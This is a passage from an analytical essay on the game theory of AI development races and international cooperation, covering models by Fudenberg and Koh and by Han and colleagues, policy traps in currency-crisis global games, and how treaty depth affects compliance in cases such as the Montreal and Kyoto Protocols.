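Tan contrasts this model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation. In the RAND model, a prisoner's dilemma turns into a coordination game once the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan says the models differ because the RAND model describes a choice made before the race begins.

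Fear of disaster can also speed up a race. Suppose a state thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 per cent chance. It then believes that deploying first lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth 20 if it values the loss from a disaster at 200, and 40 if it values the loss at 400. The more such a state fears a disaster, the more it wants to deploy before its rival does. Tan calls this the saviour premium.

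In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race in which the danger grows as the technology advances. As in their *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster would end the profits of both competing firms. Each step forward raises a firm's profits by some proportion and adds some risk. While the proportional gain is larger than the added risk, a firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the added risk is larger, the firm would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too. A race can therefore begin as one that no promise could stop and later become an assurance game.

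Whether the firms race past this point depends on trust. If each firm knows that the other is rational and sees at once when it stops, neither continues. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees the other stop only after a delay, and suspects that the other may be the kind of firm that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both stable. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever.

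Fudenberg and Koh open with remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh take these answers to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. The answers are weak evidence for that, because each side in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers a mutual pause to a mutual race and would like its rivals to think it is ready to stop.

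### When restraint does harm

In the invented example, both rivals do better if both pause, whatever the value of *C*. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies a race in which this is not always true, because developers may gain so much from speed that safety rules leave them all worse off.

They use evolutionary game theory, which follows how habits spread through a population. Most of their calculations involve 100 developers, who race in pairs. Some always follow safety procedures, some never do, and some start safely and then copy whatever their opponent did in the previous round. From time to time a developer compares its results with another's, and the better the other has done, the more likely it is to adopt the other's strategy, so no developer has to predict what a rival will do. Very rarely, a developer tries something new. The researchers calculate how much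 of the time each strategy prevails in the long run.

The length of the race matters a great deal. In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than anything developers earn along the way. Safe developers move at speed 1 and unsafe ones at a higher speed *s*, but an unsafe developer loses everything with probability *p*. In units of the prize divided by the number of rounds, two safe developers get 1/2 each and two unsafe ones get *s*(1 − *p*)/2 each. When a safe developer races an unsafe one, the unsafe developer gets *s*(1 − *p*) and the safe one gets almost nothing.

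Two safe developers therefore do better than two unsafe ones if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33 per cent when *s* is 1.5. But safety spreads only if safe developers do better than unsafe ones against an opponent who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This requires 1/2 to be greater than 3*s*(1 − *p*)/2, so *p* must be above 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 78 per cent for the same *s*.

When the level of risk is below 33 per cent, developers take risks and are better off for it. Above 78 per cent, they adopt safe practices without a regulator. They take risks that leave them worse off only in the "dilemma zone" between these figures. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator who demands safety helps only in this zone. At lower levels of risk, such rules would suppress beneficial innovation.

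The dilemma zone contains two different games. With the payoffs above, developers face a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is between 33 and 67 per cent. At 67 per cent mutual safety becomes stable, and from there to 78 per cent developers are in an assurance game. They usually end up at the worse of its two stable outcomes, where both are unsafe. Even above 78 per cent, a developer does better by being unsafe if its opponent is unsafe, so safety prevails only because most opponents are already safe.

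In a long race, the final prize is too distant to matter much, so developers care mainly about what they earn each round. In the paper's main example, each round's market is worth 4 and safety costs 1. Two safe developers then make 1 each, and two unsafe ones make 2(1 − *p*) each if nobody catches them. Both do better with unsafe development when *p* is below one half, yet safe strategies often prevail at such levels of risk, partly because developers who copy their opponents make unsafe development less rewarding. This reverses the dilemma of a short race, and Han and colleagues suggest that a regulator should encourage risk-taking. A regulator who mistook one kind of race for the other could encourage the wrong behaviour.

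*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reports that, in later versions of the short race, punishing every unsafe developer reduces unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone but also stops developers from taking risks that would have benefited them all. Letting developers promise to be safe and punishing only those who break the promise greatly reduces unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone and avoids this over-regulation.

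In these models, though, welfare means the average payoff of the developers. In the main version of the race, a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. Han and colleagues report similar results for short races in which the other racers share the loss. Neither version counts harm to people outside the race, though protecting them is the usual reason for regulating a dangerous industry. The result does show that a rule can be harmful if the risk is low enough, but it gives no reason to think that a 30 per cent chance of disaster would be low enough for the public.

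### Which remedy suits which game

Reassurance is most useful in the assurance game. In the invented example at *C* = 3, each side gains 0.875 if both pause instead of racing, and each needs to be only 43 per cent confident that the other will pause to do so itself.

At *C* = 1, reassurance would fail and could backfire. If campaigners persuaded only A to pause, A's expected payoff would fall from 0.125 to −0.15. The world might still be better off, since the risk of catastrophe would fall from 25 to 15 per cent, but A's government would have good reason to regret pausing and start racing again.

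Changing the payoffs helps at *C* = 1. Each side gains 0.20 by racing rather than pausing if its rival pauses, and 0.275 if its rival races. An expected fine above 0.20 therefore makes mutual pause stable, and one above 0.275 makes each side pause whatever the other does. Between these amounts, the rivals are in an assurance game, and each also needs reassurance that the other will pause. The required fine is smaller closer to the threshold. At *C* = 2, a fine above 0.05 makes mutual pause stable.

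Sharing the prize can also make mutual pause stable. At *C* = 1, it would be stable if a lone winner had to hand over 24 per cent of its winnings to the side that paused. Tan considers both kinds of remedy: a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, and a "windfall clause" that commits the winner to share its gains. In the numerical example with a disaster costing 200, the runner-up would have to receive about 44 per cent of the prize for the winner to wait as long as society would want.

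The deposit would have to be 400, twice the loss each side would suffer in the disaster, and Tan concedes that nobody could post such a sum against a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still help. If states forfeited a deposit of 100 whenever the system proved unsafe, they would start to deploy only when the prize was worth 37.5, rather than 12.5.

Talk alone therefore cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma, but policymakers with authority over the players can usually change the incentives, for example with a fine or a shared prize. This turns it into a different game, so the theorists who call the dilemma unsolvable by definition have a point. States have no authority above them, so they would have to build penalties and rewards into an agreement that each of them was willing to keep.

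Neither remedy adds anything at *C* = 5, where both sides pause anyway. But rivals act on the *C* they believe in, so an outsider could still help if they were mistaken about the danger. Two governments that believe *C* is 1 when it is really 5 will race, and good evidence about the danger could then achieve more than a treaty. Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates are already rising. But because of the saviour premium, a government that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's may respond to the same evidence by going faster.

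The effect of transparency depends on what it reveals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cut safety when they learn how close their rivals are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, learning that a rival has stopped generally makes it easier for a firm to stop too. But at intermediate levels of trust, a firm that expects to learn quickly of its rival's decision may wait for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Even faster detection removes this problem.

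### What assumed payoffs cannot show

None of these models measures *C*. *Against racing to AGI* warns readers to put little weight on the numbers in its payoff table beyond their order. The order is enough to identify the game, but not to work out how much trust or how large a fine is needed. Small changes in the assumptions can also change the order. If a lone racer in the invented example had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and otherwise won, *C* would have to exceed 49 before mutual pause was stable. Two governments could agree that a catastrophe would be 20 times as bad as winning would be good, and still disagree about which game they were in if one put the risk at 15 per cent and the other at 1 per cent.

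Observers also can't tell from the rivals' behavior which game they are in. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and their companies have continued to compete. They may be in a prisoner's dilemma, they may be in an assurance game but distrust one another, or each may believe that its own systems are safer than its rivals'. All three situations would look like a race from the outside, but reassurance would help only in the assurance game.

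Models with two players also make agreement look easier than it is likely to be. If a developer has four rivals and is 90 per cent sure that each will hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all four do so is only 66 per cent. In the short race of Han and colleagues, having more than two developers enlarges the dilemma zone and removes the zone in which safety prevails unaided, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat the safe ones.

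Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications. Their states choose once, although real governments can reconsider as the technology develops. The states can only race or pause, not continue more carefully. Each state also acts like a single person with one set of interests, whereas an American president faces an election every four years and may prefer a policy that brings benefits before then. A pause could therefore serve a country's interests by every measure in the model without serving the people who would have to agree to it.

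## How expectations can trap a policymaker

An outsider can help rivals in an assurance game by changing what they expect of each other. But when a policymaker takes an unusual step, people also wonder why. Economists who study currency crises have shown how this can leave the policymaker unable to control the result.

### Three zones of strength

A central bank that pegs its currency promises to keep the exchange rate fixed. Speculators attack the peg by selling the currency, and they profit if the bank gives up and the currency falls. Suppose there are many speculators, each too small to affect the outcome alone. *A* is the share of them who attack, and *θ* is the strength of the peg, which reflects the bank's ability and willingness to defend it. The bank gives up if *A* is greater than *θ*.

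The peg falls at a strength of −0.2 even if nobody attacks, and survives at 1.3 even if everybody does. At 0.6, it survives an attack by half the speculators but not by 70 per cent of them. If they all expect a general attack, each does best to join in, and the peg falls. If they all expect no attack, each would lose money by attacking, so nobody does and the peg holds. The outcome at 0.6 therefore depends on what speculators expect as well as on the peg's strength.

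This reasoning assumes that everyone knows *θ* exactly. In a global game, which Carlsson and van Damme introduced in 1993, each player sees only a private signal of *θ* that contains a small random error. Morris and Shin applied the idea to currency attacks in 1998 and found that the errors leave only one possible outcome. A speculator whose signal shows that the peg is certain to fall will attack whatever others do. One with a slightly higher signal knows that many others have probably seen such low signals, expects a large attack and joins it. The same argument then applies to successively higher signals, and a similar one works down from signals showing that the peg cannot fall. The two arguments meet at a single cutoff, and speculators attack only if their signal is below it.

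The cutoff depends on the cost of attacking. Suppose an attacker pays *r* and receives 1 if the peg falls. Let *θ*′ be the strength at which the peg barely survives, so that the share attacking at that strength is also *θ*′. If all strengths seemed equally likely beforehand, a speculator at the cutoff puts the probability that the peg will fall at 1 − *θ*′. That speculator is indifferent between attacking and not, so the expected gain, 1 − *θ*′, equals the cost, *r*. The peg therefore falls if its strength is below 1 − *r*.

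With *r* at 0.5, a peg of strength 0.6 holds and one of strength 0.4 falls. Raising *r* to 0.7 would lower the threshold to 0.3 and save the weaker peg. A central bank can raise *r* by raising interest rates, which makes it more expensive to bet against the currency. Morris and Shin's model therefore seemed to show that a bank could reduce the danger of a crisis by raising interest rates.

### What a costly defence reveals

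That conclusion holds only if speculators learn nothing from the rise in interest rates. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2003), in *Coordination and Policy Traps*, dropped this assumption, and they extended the model in *Signaling in a Global Game* (2006). Their game has three stages:

1. The bank learns *θ* and sets the interest rate. The usual rate costs it nothing, but a higher rate is costly.
2. Speculators see the interest rate and their own signals, then decide whether to attack.
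3. The bank sees the size of the attack and keeps or abandons the peg. Keeping it is worth *θ* − *A* and abandoning it is worth nothing. The bank bears the cost of a higher rate either way.

Suppose speculators will call off their attack if the bank raises the rate to a level that costs it 0.3. At the usual rate *r* is 0.5, and the errors in the signals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. The model then gives these results:

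| Strength of the peg | Share attacking at the usual rate | Bank's payoff at the usual rate | Bank's payoff at the higher rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85% | 0 | −0.10 | Bank keeps the usual rate and the peg falls |
| 0.4 | 51% | 0 | 0.10 | Bank raises the rate and the peg holds |
| 0.8 | 2% | 0.78 | 0.50 | Bank keeps the usual rate and the peg holds |

Only banks with a strength between 0.30 and about 0.51 raise the rate. Raising it lowers a bank's payoff by 0.3, which is more than the peg is worth to the weakest bank (0.2) and more than the strongest bank would lose in an attack (0.02).

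Speculators can therefore infer from a rate rise that the peg is of moderate strength. Such a peg would survive if nobody attacked and fall if everybody did, so they still can't tell whether to attack.

### How the trap works

In this example, speculators treat a large enough rate rise as a reason to stop. They could instead ignore it. The higher cost of attacking would normally discourage some of them, but in this case they also think the peg is more likely to fall, and the two effects cancel out. The bank then gains nothing by raising the rate, so it never does, and every peg weaker than 0.5 falls.

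Speculators may also expect a larger or smaller rise before they back down, and ignore anything less. Consider a bank whose peg has a strength of 0.4. If the expected rise costs 0.3, the bank pays and the peg holds. If it costs 0.45, the bank does better to give up. If no rise would make any difference, it gives up too. The peg is equally strong in all three cases, but the speculators' expectations determine both whether it survives and what the bank should do. Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap. (Lock-in can also trap a government in an inferior policy, but there the problem is the cost of changing course.)

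The trap arises only if the policy reveals information and the speculators are a crowd that has to coordinate. If the bank had to fix its rate before learning *θ*, the rate would reveal nothing and there would be only one outcome. There would also be only one outcome if the bank faced a single large speculator with very precise information, because that speculator could and would bring down any peg weaker than 1.

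The trap can still arise if the model is changed so that each speculator sees the interest rate with a small private error. It can arise even if the policy has no effect on the cost of attacking, so a bank that visibly burned money could also be trapped.

Angeletos and colleagues cite a study by Kraay, who found that raising interest rates did not systematically affect whether speculative attacks succeeded. That result is hard to reconcile with Morris and Shin's model, in which higher rates should help. It fits a version of the trap in which the speculators' reaction is partly random. But it is weak evidence for the trap, because central banks may tend to raise rates when they are already likely to lose, which would also hide any benefit from higher rates.

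### When speculators are better informed

The range of strengths at which the bank intervenes shrinks as the speculators' private information improves. Let *θ*\* be the lower end of the range, which equals the cost of the expected rise, and let *θ*\*\* be the upper end. Then

*θ*\*\* = *θ*\* + *σ*[Ψ⁻¹(1 − *rθ*\*/(1 − *r*)) − Ψ⁻¹(*θ*\*)],

where *σ* measures the size of the errors and Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of their cumulative distribution. In the example, the range runs from 0.30 to 0.51 when *σ* is 0.2, to 0.35 when it is 0.05, and to 0.31 when it is 0.01. If signals are poor, many speculators mistake a moderately strong peg for a weak one, and the bank will pay to stop them. If signals are good, few make this mistake and the bank can save its money.

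Better information does not make the result easier to predict. With *σ* at 0.01, the peg of strength 0.4 can still either hold or fall. If speculators would back down after a rise costing 0.3, the peg holds without a rise, because they can see that the bank could afford one. If they would ignore any rise, the peg falls. An observer would see no intervention in either case. Expectations still determine whether each peg of strength between 0 and 0.5 holds, although the bank almost never acts.

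This qualifies the idea that intervention matters most in the middle range. The model shows where a policymaker would choose to defend the peg, which may not be where help would do the most good. The limits of that range also depend on what people expect. If speculators came to accept a rise that cost only 0.1, even the peg of strength 0.2 would be worth defending. Changing how people interpret a policy could therefore do more good than doing more of it.

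The lower limit also depends on the assumption that a weak peg is worth less to the bank than a strong one. Angeletos and colleagues consider a bank that values a peg's survival equally, however strong the peg is. Such a bank defends even the weakest pegs that could survive, so a costly defence no longer rules out a very weak peg.

### Predictions and further risks

A model with many possible outcomes can still yield predictions. Angeletos and Pavan (2013), in *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria*, derived theirs by repeatedly eliminating strategies that could not be part of any equilibrium. In every equilibrium, weaker regimes are more likely to fall, policymakers intervene only when the regime is moderately strong, and intervention becomes very rare as private information improves. These results require that stronger regimes gain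 more from intervening to survive, so they do not apply to the bank that values every peg equally.

They also found that a policymaker who commits to a policy before learning the regime's strength can guarantee a single equilibrium, but weak policymakers always do better if they keep the option to intervene. In the currency example, committing to the usual rate would cause every peg with a strength below 0.5 to collapse, while being free to raise the rate would save some of them if speculators responded.

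Early action affects what people learn later, even if the policymaker knows no more than they do. *Intervention Policy in a Dynamic Environment*, a preliminary paper by Cong, Grenadier and Hu (2016), models a fund that faces the same shock in two periods. The fund survives a period if the share of investors who stay, plus any government support, is at least as large as the shock. Investors in the second period know whether the fund survived the first.

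Suppose investors stay only if they think the fund has at least an even chance of surviving. Without support, the fund survives a first-period shock of up to 0.5, and support of 0.2 raises that limit to 0.7. The support makes survival more likely, which encourages the next investors. But survival now shows only that the shock is below 0.7. If the government cannot afford to help again, investors may still run if the shock is 0.6. And if the fund fails despite the support, they learn that the shock is above 0.7, which is worse news than a failure without help.

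Cong and colleagues find that, under fairly general conditions, the government should spend more in the first period than in the second. But if the costs of acting in the two periods are very different, the effect on later investors can be a reason to do less early on. They illustrate the model with the American financial crisis of 2008. After Lehman Brothers failed, institutional investors withdrew more than $172 billion from money market funds within a week. Emergency lending and guarantees quickly stopped the run, but the wider market for short-term company debt then shrank by $330 billion within a month, and the government had to create another programme. The example does not show whether the first intervention made the second more or less necessary.

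An intervention can also be too strong. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (Heijmans, 2023) studies a planner who must set a subsidy before knowing how useful the subsidised action will be. As an invented example, suppose two companies can each adopt a shared safety system. Adopting is worth *x* to a company, plus 4 if the other also adopts, and refusing is worth 5. Both companies are better off adopting together if *x* is above 1. But if each sees *x* with a small private error, it adopts only if the value it sees is above 3, because a company at that cutoff sees only an even chance that the other will adopt.

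A subsidy of 2 for each company lowers the cutoff to 1 and solves the problem. It is too small to persuade a company that expects to adopt alone, but it works because each company knows that the subsidy also makes the other more likely to adopt. A subsidy of 3 lowers the cutoff to 0. If *x* then turns out to be 0.5, the planner has created a new coordination failure, because both companies adopt a system worth 4.5 to each before the subsidy, when refusing was worth 5. Heijmans gives the example of nuclear power, where an American naval officer's early preference for light-water reactors helped them dominate the industry, although there is evidence that two rival designs were better.

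A narrower offer can avoid some of the cost of a general subsidy. In *Intervention with Screening in Global Games*, Shen and Zou (2018) propose offering people who join a project a payment in return for a tax if the project succeeds. Suppose joining costs 1 and success pays 2. With no offer, people join if they think the chance of success is above 50 per cent. A payment of 0.4 now, in return for a tax of 0.6 on success, attracts those who put the chance between about 43 and 67 per cent. More confident people join without the offer, and more pessimistic people still stay out. Once everyone knows that the doubtful will join, confidence rises and few people need the offer. However, the policymaker must be able to see who joins, which Shen and Zou say rules out using the scheme against currency attacks.

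### Would an AI agreement work the same way?

A safety agreement among AI developers or states could play the part of the peg. It might commit its members to test models before release or to slow down together. The other parts of the model would correspond roughly as follows:

| Currency crisis | AI safety agreement |
|---|---|
| Strength of the peg | The share of members that could defect before the agreement collapsed |
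| Attack | Leaving the agreement or secretly breaking it |
| Private signal | What each member knows about how much defection the agreement could survive |
| Central bank | A government or international body that supports the agreement |
| Higher interest rate | Emergency inspections, sanctions or payments to members |

Suppose twenty developers join an agreement with a strength of 0.3, so it survives six defections but not seven. Its sponsor then orders emergency inspections. Members could take this as proof that the sponsor is serious, or as a sign that it has found widespread cheating. If most members expect the others to take the inspections as a bad sign, they will leave, and the inspections will have helped destroy the agreement.

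The comparison between speculators and developers works only if members of the agreement are in something like an assurance game. Although a speculator profits from a collapse and a developer might regret one, each has a reason to move if it expects enough others to move, and otherwise to stay put. In a prisoner's dilemma, a member would have a reason to leave whatever the others did, so a more favourable reading of the inspections would not keep it in the agreement.

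Published models of AI races contain some of these elements. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a middle range of maximum risk where both safe and unsafe play are stable. This range is 51.5 to 92.1 per cent if players must choose between always being safe and always being unsafe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) includes the signalling but not the crowd. In it, one state knows whether it would use powerful AI to violate a rival's sovereignty, and tries to convince the rival that it would not.

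*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* comes closest to the policy trap. Two laboratories each have private evidence of danger and decide whether to share it and whether to start a costly safety project. Even a sound warning can fail to produce joint action, because the rival may suspect that the evidence exaggerates the risk. But the model has no separate policymaker and no crowd whose members must guess what the others will do.

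Fudenberg and Koh list about ten earlier works on AI races and describe none of them as a global game. The idea that a policy trap could affect an AI agreement is therefore an inference from the currency models, and nobody appears to have tested it in a model of AI.

The biggest difference is the number of players. If an agreement has five members, each defection removes a fifth of them, and one may be enough to end it. A member that could end it alone resembles the single large speculator, and with such a speculator the policy trap disappears. Heijmans's model shows that a global game can have only a few players, but his planner reveals no private information by setting the subsidy. Whether a policy trap can arise among five developers is an open question.

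A few players can also talk to one another. On the AI Impacts blog, Katja Grace asked why Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei could not simply agree to pause, since all four had warned of the danger. Unlike a crowd of anonymous speculators, developers could at least agree in advance on what an emergency inspection would mean. But a promise to interpret an inspection calmly may help little if each developer would still leave when it suspected that the others were about to.

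An AI agreement also lacks a single defender. In a pact between the United States and China, each government would be both a defender and a possible defector. An American demand for inspections could reveal something about America's own intentions as well as the pact's strength. If several governments supported an agreement, each might wait for another to defend it. They might also know less than the developers about how many members were cheating. A government with no private information cannot reveal any by acting, so the trap would not arise. Members could still learn from whether the agreement survived, as investors do in Cong and colleagues' model.

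If the analogy holds, a sudden demand for an inspection might reveal something new about the sponsor's fears, while inspections on a schedule fixed at the start would not. That is a reason to make inspections routine. But Angeletos and Pavan's result on commitment suggests that the sponsor of a weak agreement should also keep the power to order extra ones, even though members may read them as a sign of trouble.

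## Agreements that only record what states would have done anyway

An agreement is easy to keep if it requires almost nothing of its members. By the 1990s many scholars had noticed that states usually comply with their treaties, even when nobody punishes violations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that compliance was high but thought it proved little, because states choose which treaties to sign and may mostly choose ones that already suit them.

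Downs and colleagues were replying to what they called the managerial school. Its members blamed most breaches on vague wording, a government's lack of money or skills, or economic changes it could not control. They recommended clearer rules, technical help and more openness, and saw little use for punishment.

In reply, Downs and colleagues imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting the music budget did any harm. She goes to concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and in a district that made no cuts. She counts about the same number of mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. A count of treaty violations can mislead in the same way unless we also know how hard each treaty was to keep.

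### Depth and compliance

The depth of an agreement is how far it makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose a country emits 100 units of a pollutant a year. Old factories are closing, so emissions will fall to 80 within ten years even without a treaty. The table compares two treaties the country might sign.

| | Treaty A | Treaty B |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions without the treaty | 80 | 80 |
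| Limit set by the treaty | 85 | 40 |
| Extra cut required (depth) | 0 | 40 |
| Actual emissions | 80 | 60 |
| Compliance | Full | Half of the extra cut |
| Reduction due to the treaty | 0 | 20 |

A lawyer would call the country a model member of Treaty A and a violator of Treaty B, although only Treaty B reduced pollution.

The measure of depth is only as good as the forecast of 80. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough substitutes for this forecast: the situation when the parties sign, or the trend in the years before. The first would be misleading here, because Treaty A seems to require a cut of 15 when measured against the 100 units at signing.

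Deeper agreements usually create a stronger temptation to cheat. Downs and colleagues model two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain if they cut tariffs together, but each gains more if it cheats while the other complies, and this temptation grows faster than the benefit of cooperation as the cuts get larger. The only punishment is a return to high tariffs. With the payoffs they assume, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent. We therefore could not infer from good compliance with a 5 per cent cut that countries would keep to a 30 per cent cut without stronger penalties.

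Cold War arms control fits this account fairly well. The SALT I interim agreement froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. SALT II allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. But later treaties went much further without any provision for enforcement. START cut warheads by 40 per cent, and the INF treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles in Europe. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was disappearing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what would have happened without these treaties. This reply is less convincing for the INF treaty, which the two governments signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

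The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was more like Treaty B. Scholars regard it as both the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. For example, it allowed navies to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions came closer to 36,000. We can't tell from such violations whether the treaty failed, because the fleets might have been even larger without it.

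In trade, depth and enforcement increased together. Under GATT, the earlier trade agreement, either party to a dispute could block a ruling against it. The World Trade Organization, which came with much deeper cuts in trade barriers, adopts rulings unless all its members reject them, and it authorises retaliation automatically. Downs and colleagues believe governments would not have accepted the deeper cuts without this protection against cheating.

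### Why large agreements may achieve little

No world government enforces environmental treaties, so each has to be worth keeping for every member. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied such treaties with two models. In one, the number of members, the terms of the treaty and the behaviour of outsiders all depend on one another. In the other, countries deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a defector, but only with punishments they would still be willing to carry out after the defection. In both models, when many countries share a resource, a treaty can achieve little more than they would achieve separately.

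A simpler example shows why. Suppose each of 100 identical countries loses 3.5 if it cuts its pollution, and each cut gives all 100 countries a gain of 1. No country would cut alone, because it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. If all of them cut, each would gain 100 and lose 3.5, leaving it 96.5 better off.

Now suppose some countries form a group that does whatever is best for its members. Three members would each lose 3.5 and gain 3 by cutting, so they would not cut. Four would each lose 3.5 and gain 4, a net gain of 0.5. None of the four wants to leave, because the other three would then stop cutting. The agreement stops at four members because a fifth country gets 4 outside the group without cutting, and would get only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 inside it.

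If a cut costs 95.5 instead, the same reasoning leads to an agreement with 96 members.

| Cost of a cut | Members | Total gain from the agreement | Total gain if all 100 countries cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4 | 386 | 9,650 |
| 95.5 | 96 | 432 | 450 |

The larger agreement has 24 times as many members but achieves only slightly more. It can attract so many because cooperation is barely worthwhile, and would not be worthwhile at all without nearly every member.

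*A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) finds that the largest number of countries able to sustain full cooperation ranges from fewer than three for some problems to 200 or more for others. This number falls as the total gain from cooperation rises.

This pessimistic result assumes that members can respond to a defector only by ceasing to cut, which hurts them too. Suppose instead that a country that does not cut loses 0.05 in trade with each country that does. Staying out saves it 2.5, the cost of a cut minus its own share of the benefit. Once more than 50 countries are cutting, an outsider would lose more than 2.5 in trade, so it joins, and eventually all 100 do. If fewer than 50 are cutting, outsiders still do better by staying out. The penalty creates something like an assurance game, in which the task is to get enough countries to start. Real trade penalties also hurt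 the countries that impose them, so those countries may not carry out the threat.

The result also depends on the assumption that all countries are alike. A country that gained 5 from each cut, rather than 1, would cut its own pollution without a treaty. It could also pay another country 3 to do the same, and both would be better off. The example leaves out any threshold at which damage suddenly becomes catastrophic. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg later studied such thresholds in the laboratory.

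### The Montreal Protocol and the default outcome

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is often cited as the most successful environmental treaty. It controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans and damage the ozone layer that shields the earth from the sun's ultraviolet light. The original agreement required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 1998. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) reports that 183 countries had ratified the treaty and that global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 per cent.

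Sunstein compared the Montreal Protocol with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which limited greenhouse gas emissions from industrialised countries. The Montreal figures below are the Environmental Protection Agency's estimates from the time, in billions of 1985 dollars. Sunstein compiled the Kyoto figures from an analysis by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, in billions of 1990 dollars. Both sets count only costs and benefits to the United States.

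| | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, all parties comply | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal, United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto, all parties comply | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto, United States acts alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

On these figures, the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma over either treaty, because it would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did and would lose from Kyoto even if every country complied. Most of the projected benefit of Montreal came from preventing skin cancer, including about five million American deaths by 2165, and it depended on giving harm in the distant future nearly as much weight as harm today. Sunstein does not vouch for the numbers, but he argues that officials and senators had a rough sense of them and acted accordingly. The Senate ratified Montreal unanimously, and in 1997 it unanimously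 resolved that the United States should reject any climate agreement that would harm its economy or set no limits for developing countries.

Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that Sunstein had underestimated the differences between the two problems. Far more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and dealing with it requires broader and deeper measures. These differences are another reason Kyoto was harder, but they do not undermine the claim that Montreal was cheap for the United States.

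American behaviour before 1987 supports that claim. Consumers halved their purchases of aerosol sprays after scientists' warnings in 1974, and the government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Sunstein cites a 1997 study by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, which found that many countries cut CFC emissions before the protocol took effect and by more than it required. Downs and colleagues quote an earlier version of that study, which concluded that the protocol "codified reductions in CFC emissions that polluters were voluntarily prepared to accomplish". They also quote Barrett's view that the protocol may not have done much better than countries acting separately.

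A treaty may prompt cuts before it takes effect. The United States had been pressing for international controls since 1983, and companies could see that rules might be coming. Sunstein allows that the negotiations may have encouraged early cuts by spreading information and giving companies a reason to develop substitutes. American producers, especially DuPont, were more eager to invest in substitutes if they expected to sell them around the world.

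By the American estimates, other countries' participation was worth another $2,202 billion to the United States, at no extra cost. On the same projections, the ozone layer would shrink by 50 per cent by 2100 with no controls, by 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and by 1.2 per cent under the protocol. These projections assume that other countries would have done little without the protocol, which Murdoch and Sandler's evidence calls into question. The protocol's value therefore depends on what those countries would have done anyway.

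Western Europe wanted only a freeze on CFCs, and Britain in particular was protecting a large exporter, Imperial Chemical Industries. The Montreal Protocol's 50 per cent cut was a compromise between that position and an American proposal for 95 per cent, so it probably went beyond what European governments would have done at the time. But within a few years they were asking for a complete phase-out by 2000. By then the scientific evidence was stronger and Imperial Chemical Industries had seen that it could profit from substitutes, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the protocol.

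The case that the protocol had a real effect is stronger for developing countries. Their use of CFCs was low but growing, and they did not think cuts were worth the cost. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had produced over 90 per cent of the world's CFCs. The protocol let developing countries increase their use for ten years before they had to reduce it, and a fund, initially of $400 million, helped pay for the change. The threat of trade sanctions gave them a further reason to comply. The simplest version of Barrett's argument leaves out both of these remedies. The early cuts that Murdoch and Sandler studied provide little evidence of the remedies' effect, because developing countries' main obligations began much later.

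The protocol thus seems to have required little of the United States beyond what it would have done anyway, somewhat more of Europe, and the most of countries that had to be paid to take part. An average across all the members would hide these differences.

Kyoto varied even more. The figures that Sunstein reports for 2003 came well before the deadline of 2008 to 2012, but they show how far apart the members were:

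| | Target, relative to 1990 | Actual change, 1990 to 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0% | −38.5% |
| Estonia | −8% | −50.8% |
| New Zealand | 0% | +22.5% |
| Canada | −6% | +24.2% |

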